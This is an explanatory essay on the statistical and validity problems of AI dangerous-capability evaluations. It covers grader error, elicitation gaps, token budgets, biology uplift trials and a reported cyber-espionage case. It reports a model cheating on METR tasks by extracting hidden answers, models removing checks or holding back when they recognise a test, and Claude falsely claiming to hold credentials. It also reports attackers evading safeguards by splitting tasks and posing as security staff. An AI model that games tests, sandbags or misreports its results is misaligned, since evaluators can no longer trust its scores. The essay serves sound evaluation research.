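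None of the three tests measures misuse, but researchers already use the technique in misuse research. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the laboratory trial that CSIS cites, allowed for differences in participants' skill in much the same way. The narrower intervals require extra assumptions, only some of which evaluators can check. The hardest to defend is that the questions resemble a random draw from the wider class. Experts write the misuse questions they can think of and may safely ask, so even a good estimate of generalised accuracy applies only to questions like theirs, which may not closely resemble an attack.

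The method has very little data to use when there are only a few tasks. An evaluator who tests models only on The Last Ones, a single network, cannot estimate how much difficulty varies between networks. AISI had only two such networks in May 2026, so it left them out of its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete.

### Errors that no interval includes

The calculations so far assume that each recorded success was real. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, but the grader passes 10% of the wrong answers and fails 5% of the right ones. The expected score is 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 27%. After 10,000 answers, the 95% interval would be about 26–28%, which excludes the true rate. More answers would narrow the interval around 27%, making the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. Some of the AI graders in the joint exercise made far more errors than this.

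Leaked questions cause a similar error. If a model could answer half of a 200-question test without having seen the questions, but 40 of them were in its training data with their answers, it would score about 60%, with an interval of 53–67%. In July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that withholds its data from developers for this reason, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports.

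An evaluator can also set up the test wrongly. In the Zero Energy tests, a fault in the network's router let the models pose as machines already inside the network. According to Help Net Security, the models could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The interval of 74–100% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore applies to an easier network than AISI meant to build. The success rate on the intended network could be much lower, and more runs of the faulty test would not reveal this.

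### Three estimates for one model

Analysts also have to choose how to turn raw results into a number, and one choice can affect that number more than all the sampling error. A clear example comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The 228 tasks in its test are mostly in software, so the result doesn't measure misuse risk, but a misuse test would have the same statistical problem.

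In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
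| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval from the standard rule contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for the chance that METR picked unusually easy or hard tasks, but not for the chance that it should have scored them differently. It's hard to say which rule is right. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, but it might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids that judgement but removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why that rule's upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

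METR declined to call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This was reasonable, but it means the most elaborate measurement in the evaluation contributed little to the conclusion.

Less dramatic choices also affect results. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model that had inflated some recent time horizons by up to a quarter. It also found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7 when it excluded publicly available tasks. Leaked answers could explain the drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that a few tasks had a large effect.

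### Whether precise intervals mislead

Some critics would conclude that intervals do more harm than good. An interval such as "5 to 40 hours" looks like the product of a mature science, so it may lead readers to trust a doubtful test more than a bare number would. One of the original METR study's main authors shares part of this concern. He wrote in a January 2026 METR post that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

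The underlying data can be sparse. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people drew large conclusions about progress in 2025 from a part of the test with only 14 tasks. The post adds that a company could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps unintentionally, because the topics of those tasks were public. METR later added more tasks, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the times for the rest.

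Still, leaving out the interval would make the misreading worse. Three successes and then six would look like a doubling, and readers couldn't see how little ten runs prove. METR's intervals are also too wide to make the test look very precise. Even after METR added tasks, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate.

METR also checked whether its estimates would stay within their intervals under other reasonable analysis choices. It fitted differently shaped curves to the same results and tried to correct for errors in the human task times, which the intervals don't cover. Some of these changes cut the estimates for recent models by about a third, but most results stayed inside the original intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the intervals cover it.

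The reply makes a convincing case for publishing intervals, but not for trusting them to cover everything. METR's intervals were wide enough to cover the results of the alternative analyses it tried in March, but three months later, changing a single scoring rule moved the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol far outside them. An evaluator can find out whether her intervals are wide enough only by redoing the analysis under other defensible rules.

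## Whether the test drew out the model's full ability

If poor instructions or a short time limit stopped a model from succeeding in a test, reanalyzing the results can't show whether it might have succeeded under better conditions. Evaluators therefore work on the test conditions first. This is called *elicitation*, and it means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

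Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking exercises with an evaluator's first prompt, and 45% after she spends a week improving the prompt and the tools. A criminal group that spent six months on the same model might reach 60%. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what evaluators got from a model and what a capable misuser could get, here 15 percentage points. The evaluator can only estimate this gap, because she hasn't measured what the group could achieve.

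### Why a score is normally a lower bound

A success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have misread the instructions, run out of time or refused. Evaluators therefore normally read a score as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better elicitation might reveal more.

This reading is wrong if something in the test, such as leaked answers or a loophole, pushes the score above the model's real ability. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives examples such as a model that looks up the answers online or removes the checks that its work fails.

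Elicitation can inflate a score if the evaluator fits her prompts too closely to the test questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts on those questions and reports the best result will get about 70% on average, by luck. On new questions, the winning prompt would score about 50%.

Lenient grading also inflates scores, and the leniency may come from the scoring rule rather than the grader. In one part of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit many answers without learning which were right, and AISI's researchers counted a success if any answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced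 it with a worse one. A user who couldn't tell which answers were right would not have achieved the higher success rate.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model holds back, its score is still a lower bound on its ability, but the evaluator can no longer estimate how much higher that ability is, because all her elicitation experiments may contain the same clues that the model is being tested.

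### Where the gap comes from

An evaluator can estimate how much one condition matters by changing it while keeping the questions and grading the same. To test the effect of the prompt, she compares the original wording with an improved version on questions she didn't use to improve it. If several independent rewrites barely raise the score, the prompt probably isn't what is limiting the model's performance.

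She compares runs with and without each tool. Removing a single tool had no significant effect in the government institutes' joint exercise, but a misuser may build a tool that the institutes lacked. AISI's researchers acknowledge that the software connecting a model to its tools can also substantially change the results when it is built for a particular test.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. A model that declines to answer a chemistry question gets no marks for it, even if it is able to answer correctly. The evaluator can count the refusals in the test records, but the count may be too low, because a model can also avoid a question with a vague answer that looks like a lack of ability. If the developer allows it, the evaluator can also repeat the test on a version without safeguards. NIST suggests considering tests both with and without safeguards.

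Further training can increase a model's abilities. An evaluator can measure the gain by training a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the test, but not on the test questions themselves, and comparing the copy's results with the original's. Many outside evaluators lack the access to do this. The gain matters only for actors who could do the same training, which for an open-weight model includes anyone with enough skill and computing power.

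Time and expertise are the hardest to measure. Evaluators can record the best score after each day of work and see whether it is still rising. They can also give the model to a second team with different skills. If the second team does much better, the first had not reached the model's limit. If both teams stop at the same score, that may be the limit, but they may also have missed the same technique.

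These effects interact. A better tool may be useless unless the model has enough time to use it, so an evaluator also needs to test the most promising combinations.

### The same models with larger budgets

Computing budget is easier to study because evaluators can raise or lower it. They usually measure it in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI researchers gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five public tests. They also let the models summarise their earlier work when it became too long, and submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit alone.

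| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

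The small gains in the table don't all have the same explanation. HealthBench scores hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold, so the old limit was not holding the models back. The two software tests already had large budgets, and the researchers less than doubled them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that starting from a lower budget, and raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on those two tests by about 25%. The size of the gain therefore depends on how tightly the original test limited the budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gains varied greatly between models.

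The researchers also looked at ten models' results on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They judged whether scores were still rising by comparing the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half of it:

slope = (success rate at full budget − success rate at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in token budget. If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the slope is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The researchers treated a slope below 1 point as a sign that the score was levelling off. By that rule, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

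However, the rule is easy to trigger, because two successes in the second half of the budget, out of 355 attempts (five at each of 71 tasks), are enough to put a model's slope above 1 point. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work with the security company Irregular, provides better evidence that the usual limits were too low. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

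A low token limit tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and in cybersecurity those are the most like a complete attack. For each of 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take that person an hour took millions of tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated attack, until it had at least 30 million.

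The token limit can greatly change a headline figure. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, the limit used for AISI's published cyber trend, and about 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be partly an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours when it published the trend in May 2026. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may understate the abilities of this year's models much more.

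A model's score depends on feedback as well as budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they didn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure usually can't check the answer without doing the experiment. Testing with feedback is therefore realistic for much of cybersecurity but may overstate the help a model would give a novice in chemistry or biology.

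### The International Network's procedure

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It treats elicitation as an experiment, with separate data for trying things out and for the final measurement. In outline, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. She divides the test questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. She records how she divided them and why.
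2. She tries the exploratory questions by hand, reads the answers and checks that the scores roughly match those the developer has published. A large difference may mean that the company hosting the model is running it with a fault or with reduced capabilities.
3. She adjusts the prompts, format and settings on the tuning set. For each change, she records what she altered, why, and what happened. She also keeps a record of the settings she rejected.
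4. She chooses how much reasoning the model may do and how many attempts it gets. She documents these settings, the model version and the company hosting it.
5. She decides whether to leave the safeguards on and gives her reason. If she tries to get past them, she documents the methods and their effects.
6. She compares any AI grader with human graders on a representative sample. She also states how she combines repeated attempts, since "at least one success in ten" and "the average of ten" measure different things.
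7. She runs the final set only after she has finished tuning, and reports that result with its uncertainty. She keeps the full logs and reads them, especially those of failed attempts, to look for misunderstandings, refusals and cheating.

The separation in the first step addresses the problem of the lucky prompt. The Network considers tuning on the final questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The records also let a reader see whether the evaluator spent an afternoon or a month on elicitation, which the score alone doesn't show.

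When questions are scarce, though, this separation leaves too few for a precise final measurement. A test with 40 expert-written questions would leave only 8 to 12. If the model answered five of ten correctly, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 81%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions available for tuning matters more than the share. An evaluator with only one simulated company network cannot divide it, so she has to tune on a different network or accept that her set-up may suit this one unusually well.

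The guide also leaves out tests of safeguards, human uplift trials and tests of AI agents, though the Network expects many of the practices to apply to agents. It doesn't define how much effort is enough, and the Network leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize. An evaluator could follow all seven steps on a small budget, document everything properly and still get far less from the model than a determined misuser would.

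### Allowing for a better-resourced attacker

If a threat actor could put more effort or resources into elicitation than the evaluators did, NIST advises evaluators to "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results", but it does not prescribe a calculation for doing so.

The gap between what a test draws out of a model and what an actor could draw out depends on the actor in the threat profile. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state actor: organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. It suggests assessing whether each could build tools, train the model on private data, get past safeguards or steal the model's parameters. A state might do all of these, but a lone novice might do none, in which case a skilled evaluator may get more out of the model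 than the novice could.

Sometimes evaluators can reduce the gap instead of estimating it. When a team testing safeguards can't match an attacker's time or skill, NIST suggests making the team's task easier, for instance by giving it more access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. For the remaining gap, the evaluator can add a safety margin, extend the performance curve or state the attacker's budget. Each of these involves a choice, which is arbitrary to the extent that two careful evaluators with the same evidence could choose differently and neither could show the other was wrong.

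A safety margin means acting as if the model had done better than it did. If a developer's threshold is 50% and the margin is 10 points, the developer takes precautions at 40%. This is inexpensive and easy to apply, and it can cover unmeasured reasons why a score falls short of the model's full ability. But the method gives no basis for choosing 10 points rather than 5 or 20. In AISI's experiments, raising the budget added 0.3 points on one test and nearly 12 on another, so a standard margin would fit badly. A margin is easier to defend if it is based on gains that evaluators have measured on the same test, although newer models may gain more than the models used to set it.

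Extending the curve uses more of the evidence. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 2.5 million tokens, 26% with 5 million and 32% with 10 million. At six points per doubling, it should solve about 46% with 50 million. Two evaluators would get similar answers from these data, as long as they didn't extend the line far. At a billion tokens the same line gives 72%, but the curve could flatten long before that, as the HealthBench curves did. AISI is still developing ways to predict the results of runs with large token budgets from runs with small ones. The line also covers only computing budget, not the effect of a new tool or further training. To decide where on the line to stop, the evaluator still has to estimate how much the attacker can spend.

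The third approach makes that view explicit. The evaluator might report how often the model succeeds when an attacker spends up to $1,000 on computing, uses ordinary tools and does no further training. At $10 an attempt, $1,000 buys 100 attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success, provided the attacker can recognise a success and a failure doesn't expose him. Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of the attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 20 attempts cost $200 and four succeed, the cost per success is $50.

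Evaluators can also disagree about the $1,000, because few people know what criminals spend. Evidence from police or intelligence agencies could help settle that disagreement, but it would not help settle one about a round-number margin. A reader who thinks $1,000 is too low can also ask for the result at $10,000. The budget needs a date, because the same money will buy more tokens as prices fall, and it has to include skill and access.

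A stated attacker budget is therefore the least arbitrary of the three, and evaluators can often afford to test at that budget directly. AISI's cyber attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and always less than $60. An evaluator worried about a small gang has little reason to stop at a lower limit and guess the results at higher ones. For a state, she may have to extrapolate beyond the budgets she can afford to test, and add a margin for the tools and training she could not reproduce.

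## Whether a test result carries over to real misuse

An evaluator who has matched an attacker's budget and tools still knows only how well the model does on her own tasks. Those tasks may not measure the ability she is worried about, and even if they do, the result may not hold for an actual attacker working outside the test setting.

### Construct and external validity

A test needs both construct validity, meaning that it measures the right ability, and *external validity*, the degree to which its result holds outside the test conditions. A written exam on road signs has poor construct validity as a test of driving, because someone can pass it without being able to steer. A lap of an empty practice track does measure driving, but its external validity is limited, since the learner may panic on a motorway in the rain. An examiner can improve the track test by adding traffic and bad weather,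 but adding questions about road signs will not make the written exam test steering.

"Dangerous capability" is too broad to be a single construct. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics and separately scored the hazardous knowledge a model disclosed when asked directly, how well its safeguards withstood repeated attempts to bypass them, and how usable its answers were once it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their safeguards held. When safeguards failed, the models with the strongest ones didn't give less usable answers. Two evaluators could therefore rank the same models differently, depending on which score they called dangerous capability.

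Three experts checked a sample of the results and found that the AI grader ranked them in roughly the right order but scored them about 18 to 24 points too high on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to compare models, not to judge how dangerous any model is in absolute terms.

### Five relations between a test and the misuse

An appendix to NIST's draft guide, on the characteristics of measurement tasks, lists five ways a test task can relate to the misuse task. The test task can closely match the misuse task, serve as a safe proxy for it, cover one of its subtasks, require similar skills, or be a simpler version of it. The table applies these relations to the extortion gang that wants to lock up dental practices' patient records. Its examples and conclusions are inferences from the five relations, not NIST's wording.

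| Relation | Example | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | Break into a copy of a real practice's network and encrypt invented records | It can probably do the real task under similar conditions | It probably can't, if the evaluator drew out its full ability |
| Safe proxy | The same attack, but leaving a harmless marker file instead of encrypting anything | It can probably do the real task, unless the substitute is easier | It probably can't, unless the substitute is harder |
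| Subtask | Only the break-in | It removes one obstacle for the gang | The gang has to get this step from somewhere else |
| Similar skills | A capture-the-flag exercise on unrelated software | There is reason to run a closer test | Weak reassurance, because skills may not transfer |
| Simpler task | Break into an old server with a well-known flaw | Very little about a well-defended practice | Fairly strong evidence that it can't do the harder task |

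When a task is simpler than real misuse, a model's failure is much stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than success is that it has it. Evaluators who want to rule out an ability with little effort should therefore start with an easy task. This no longer works once models pass the easy tasks, as they now do in much of biology and cybersecurity.

Testing only some subtasks can mislead, because the untested steps may decide the outcome. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how the Aum Shinrikyo cult made a nerve agent and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 14 people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult had not worked out how to spread the agent. A test of whether the cult could make the agent would have measured that ability correctly but predicted the death toll poorly. Most biological evaluations of AI also focus on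 designing and producing a pathogen. A researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, told Transformer that the operational side is less well understood.

### Questions that models answer better than virologists

SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which many developers use to judge biological risk. Its questions describe laboratory experiments and ask how to carry them out or what went wrong. The questions leave out explicitly hazardous material, so they test skills similar to those needed for misuse but don't closely match the misuse itself.

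According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the original test has 322 questions. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets a mark only for choosing all the correct ones and no incorrect ones. About three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and averaged 22%, while recent models working alone scored 55–61%.

This scoring rule magnifies differences. Suppose every question had six statements and each judgement were independent. An expert who judged 80% of the statements correctly would get 26% of the questions right (0.8⁶), and a model that judged 90% correctly would get 53% (0.9⁶). The model would score about twice as high with only ten percentage points more accuracy per statement. The experts also worked alone, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question, whereas a virologist with a failed experiment can ask a colleague.

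AI models' lead over experts has held up on a newer version of the VCT. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam. The July 2026 version of the test has 279 questions, and Reflection AI used the 107 that don't require images. The best model scored 56.4% and experts scored 21.1%.

The same report gives reason to doubt that these tests measure one general biological ability. Beam came joint third on the VCT and first on a test about human pathogens, but eighth on a test of general molecular biology, about 11 points behind the leader. Its 0.3-point lead on the pathogen test may be luck, but the 11-point gap is harder to explain that way. Reflection AI adds that the VCT does not directly measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model would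 help anyone make a virus, but it is a good reason to run a test closer to real misuse.

### Novices with models at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, tested people using AI models. Ten people without a science background, several with degrees in subjects such as English and film, answered written biology questions. They could use the internet for every task, but alternated between tasks with and without access to AI models.

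On 60 VCT questions, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, an uplift of 22.6 percentage points. The experts averaged 22.2%. The novices' score without models is close to the 6.25% that coin tosses would produce on the shortest questions, which require getting all four statements right.

The novices' lead over the experts is less impressive than it looks, because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts, who had no AI models. The result also depends heavily on who took part, because all the answers came from ten people. Some participants in the wider study had experience of testing models or writing prompts.

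Across all eight sets of tasks, with 57 participants, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats 4.16 as if it were the ratio of the accuracies. The difference between the two ratios is modest here, but it grows as success becomes more common. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio is 4, but accuracy is only 1.6 times as high.

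Models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. Many participants evidently could not tell when to trust a model. Those who said they were completely certain of an answer were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. A confident mistake that loses one mark on a test can set laboratory work back by weeks.

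The uplift disappeared on one long virology exercise, where participants scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the main published paper on the method, which may have provided much of the help a model would otherwise give. This is weak evidence, because only 15 people did the exercise and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

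On safeguards, the study's summary states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information. But the researchers counted everyone whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, including people who may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

### Novices with models in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested novices in a laboratory rather than at a desk. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 people with little lab experience access to a fully equipped lab for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

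Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, so participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

In NIST's terms, the trial used safe proxies for several subtasks. It left out two obstacles a real attacker would face, obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some steps. It also imposed limits an attacker might not have, such as an eight-week deadline and a ban on studying between sessions or asking anyone for help.

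Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Novices like those who gained more than 20 points on the virology questions showed no measurable gain on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance.

### What the null result leaves open

The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower among people with models. Newcombe's method, which combines a Wilson interval for each group and works well with small counts, gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −9.9 to +6.9 points. At the upper end, models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 13.5%, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. The researchers' own interval for the ratio of the two success rates, 0.24 to 2.62 around an estimate of 0.79, doesn't rule it out either.

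The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Several secondary results suggest that the models may have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

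After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that access improved the chance of success. The upper limit is the same as the one for the core sequence, but the two figures come from different calculations and describe different things.

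The combined estimate is more precise because it uses results from the easier tasks, at which many people succeeded, to estimate the effect on the harder ones. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the combined estimate is 1.32. Using the easier tasks this way makes sense if models help with each task to a similar degree. The participants' chat records give some reason to doubt that, since people got usable instructions for growing cells but the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The statistical model lets the effect vary between tasks, but only nine people completed the core sequence, so there is little evidence of how much it varies.

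The trial is far more informative about very large effects. If models had made these novices five times as likely to complete the core sequence, about 25 of the 77 would be expected to finish it, but only four did. This is strong evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It does not rule out a doubling of that likelihood, and it provides no direct evidence about trained biologists.

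### Whether the result holds for models of late 2026

How far the result applies to newer models depends on why the 2025 models didn't help more. One explanation is that participants lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. If so, improving the written advice would make little difference. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

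Another explanation is that the advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a new analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of the participants' chat records. It found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If errors were a large part of the problem, newer models have already reduced it.

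Both explanations are probably partly right, but there is reason to put less weight on tacit knowledge than biologists often do. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their team's laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. This is expert opinion, not experimental evidence, and it comes from the organisation that wrote the VCT. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

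But more accurate advice doesn't guarantee more success in the laboratory. The 2025 models also did well on written tests before the trial. Only another laboratory trial can show whether 2026 models lead to more success, and no comparable trial of them appears to have been published by late November 2026. Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year.

Newer evidence about experts comes from written protocols, not laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level experts who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than experts with only the internet. Every protocol still contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than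 novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial found no sign that participants with more biology experience benefited more, but it was unlikely to detect such a pattern because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice.

Until the follow-up appears, the trial's upper limits apply only to the models it tested. Newer models may well help more, and the 2025 data set no limit on how much more. A finding of clear benefit would have stayed relevant for longer, because later models would be unlikely to lose that benefit.

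### Cybersecurity and a real espionage campaign

Cybersecurity evaluators can get much closer to the real task. They can set up an isolated machine with the same software that companies use and let the model carry out a real attack on it without harming anyone. These tests usually leave out people, such as an administrator who notices something odd and shuts the system down, or an attacker who gives up for fear of being caught.

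Evaluators can also compare some of their results with actual attacks, since companies discover break-ins and developers can see from their records how customers used a model. Evaluators can't make this comparison in biology because, as Transformer points out, no biological attack with AI help has happened yet.

The best-known case for such a comparison is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The attackers got round the safeguards by dividing the operation into innocent-looking tasks and posing as employees of a security company.

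The campaign is some evidence that cybersecurity test results carry over to real misuse, because Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected login details, which are the kinds of steps that evaluators give models in practice networks. But Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An automatically checked test can hide this problem, because a false claim just counts as a failure there, while real attackers have to spend time finding out that it is false.

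The evidence has serious limits. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could check. The 80–90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not its uplift. A state-sponsored group can attack companies without AI, and nobody knows how many of the 30 it would have broken into on its own. Anthropic could also report only campaigns it detected on its own service, so it would have missed attackers who hid better or ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

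One case therefore shows that this kind of misuse happens, but not how accurate the tests are. To measure their accuracy, evaluators would need to collect many incidents, including failed attacks, and compare each one with what earlier tests of the same model had led them to expect.

### Whether uplift should be the main measure

Some researchers want evaluators to focus on what people achieve with a model, since the model's own scores can be very different. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift should be a core safety measure. Red-teaming usually stops once a model has produced something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use that output or could have found it with a search engine. Developers already promise to watch for models that significantly help people build weapons, but they measure this help in incompatible ways.

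Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Including the AI alone shows whether people contribute anything or only pass on the model's answers. The Scale AI study had all three conditions, so it could show that novices often wasted the models' help. The laboratory trial left out the AI-alone condition because a chatbot can't do physical lab work.

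Their main measure is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. This ratio is easy to understand and lets evaluators compare different tasks, but it is unstable when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial it was 0.79, but it would have been 1.3 if three people without AI had completed the core sequence instead of five.

If somebody succeeds with AI and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio of the two success rates is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. But a group of 76 people with a true success rate of 3% would have about a 10% chance of producing no successes. Evaluators should therefore report both success rates and their difference alongside the ratio.

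The proposal deals better with null results. Evaluators would decide beforehand how large an effect would worry them, then use an *equivalence test* to check whether the data exclude an effect that large, instead of reporting "no significant difference". The laboratory trial would pass if the threshold were a fivefold increase, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, but fail if it were a doubling. Fivefold seems too lenient for a catastrophic harm, because doubling the chance of success already doubles the expected damage from each attempt.

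A stricter limit makes the cost objection much stronger. The proposal calls for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. With a starting success rate of 6.6%, a standard calculation gives about 50 people per group to detect a fivefold increase and more than 500 to detect a doubling. The trial to detect a doubling would need about seven times as many people as Active Site had, each for eight weeks in a laboratory.

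Delay is just as hard to avoid. Hindustan Times counted four new leading models with better biological abilities in the six months that Active Site took to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift. Researchers would then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run a new trial only if the prediction was alarming. This could work for tasks with dozens of comparable trials, but laboratory biology has only one large trial, and its result was very different from what people had feared based on benchmark scores.

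The ethical objection limits what any trial can establish. Making parts of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Hindustan Times describes a Microsoft team that designed altered DNA sequences to see whether suppliers' security checks would catch them. The team never tested whether the sequences worked, because others might have interpreted making them as developing a weapon.

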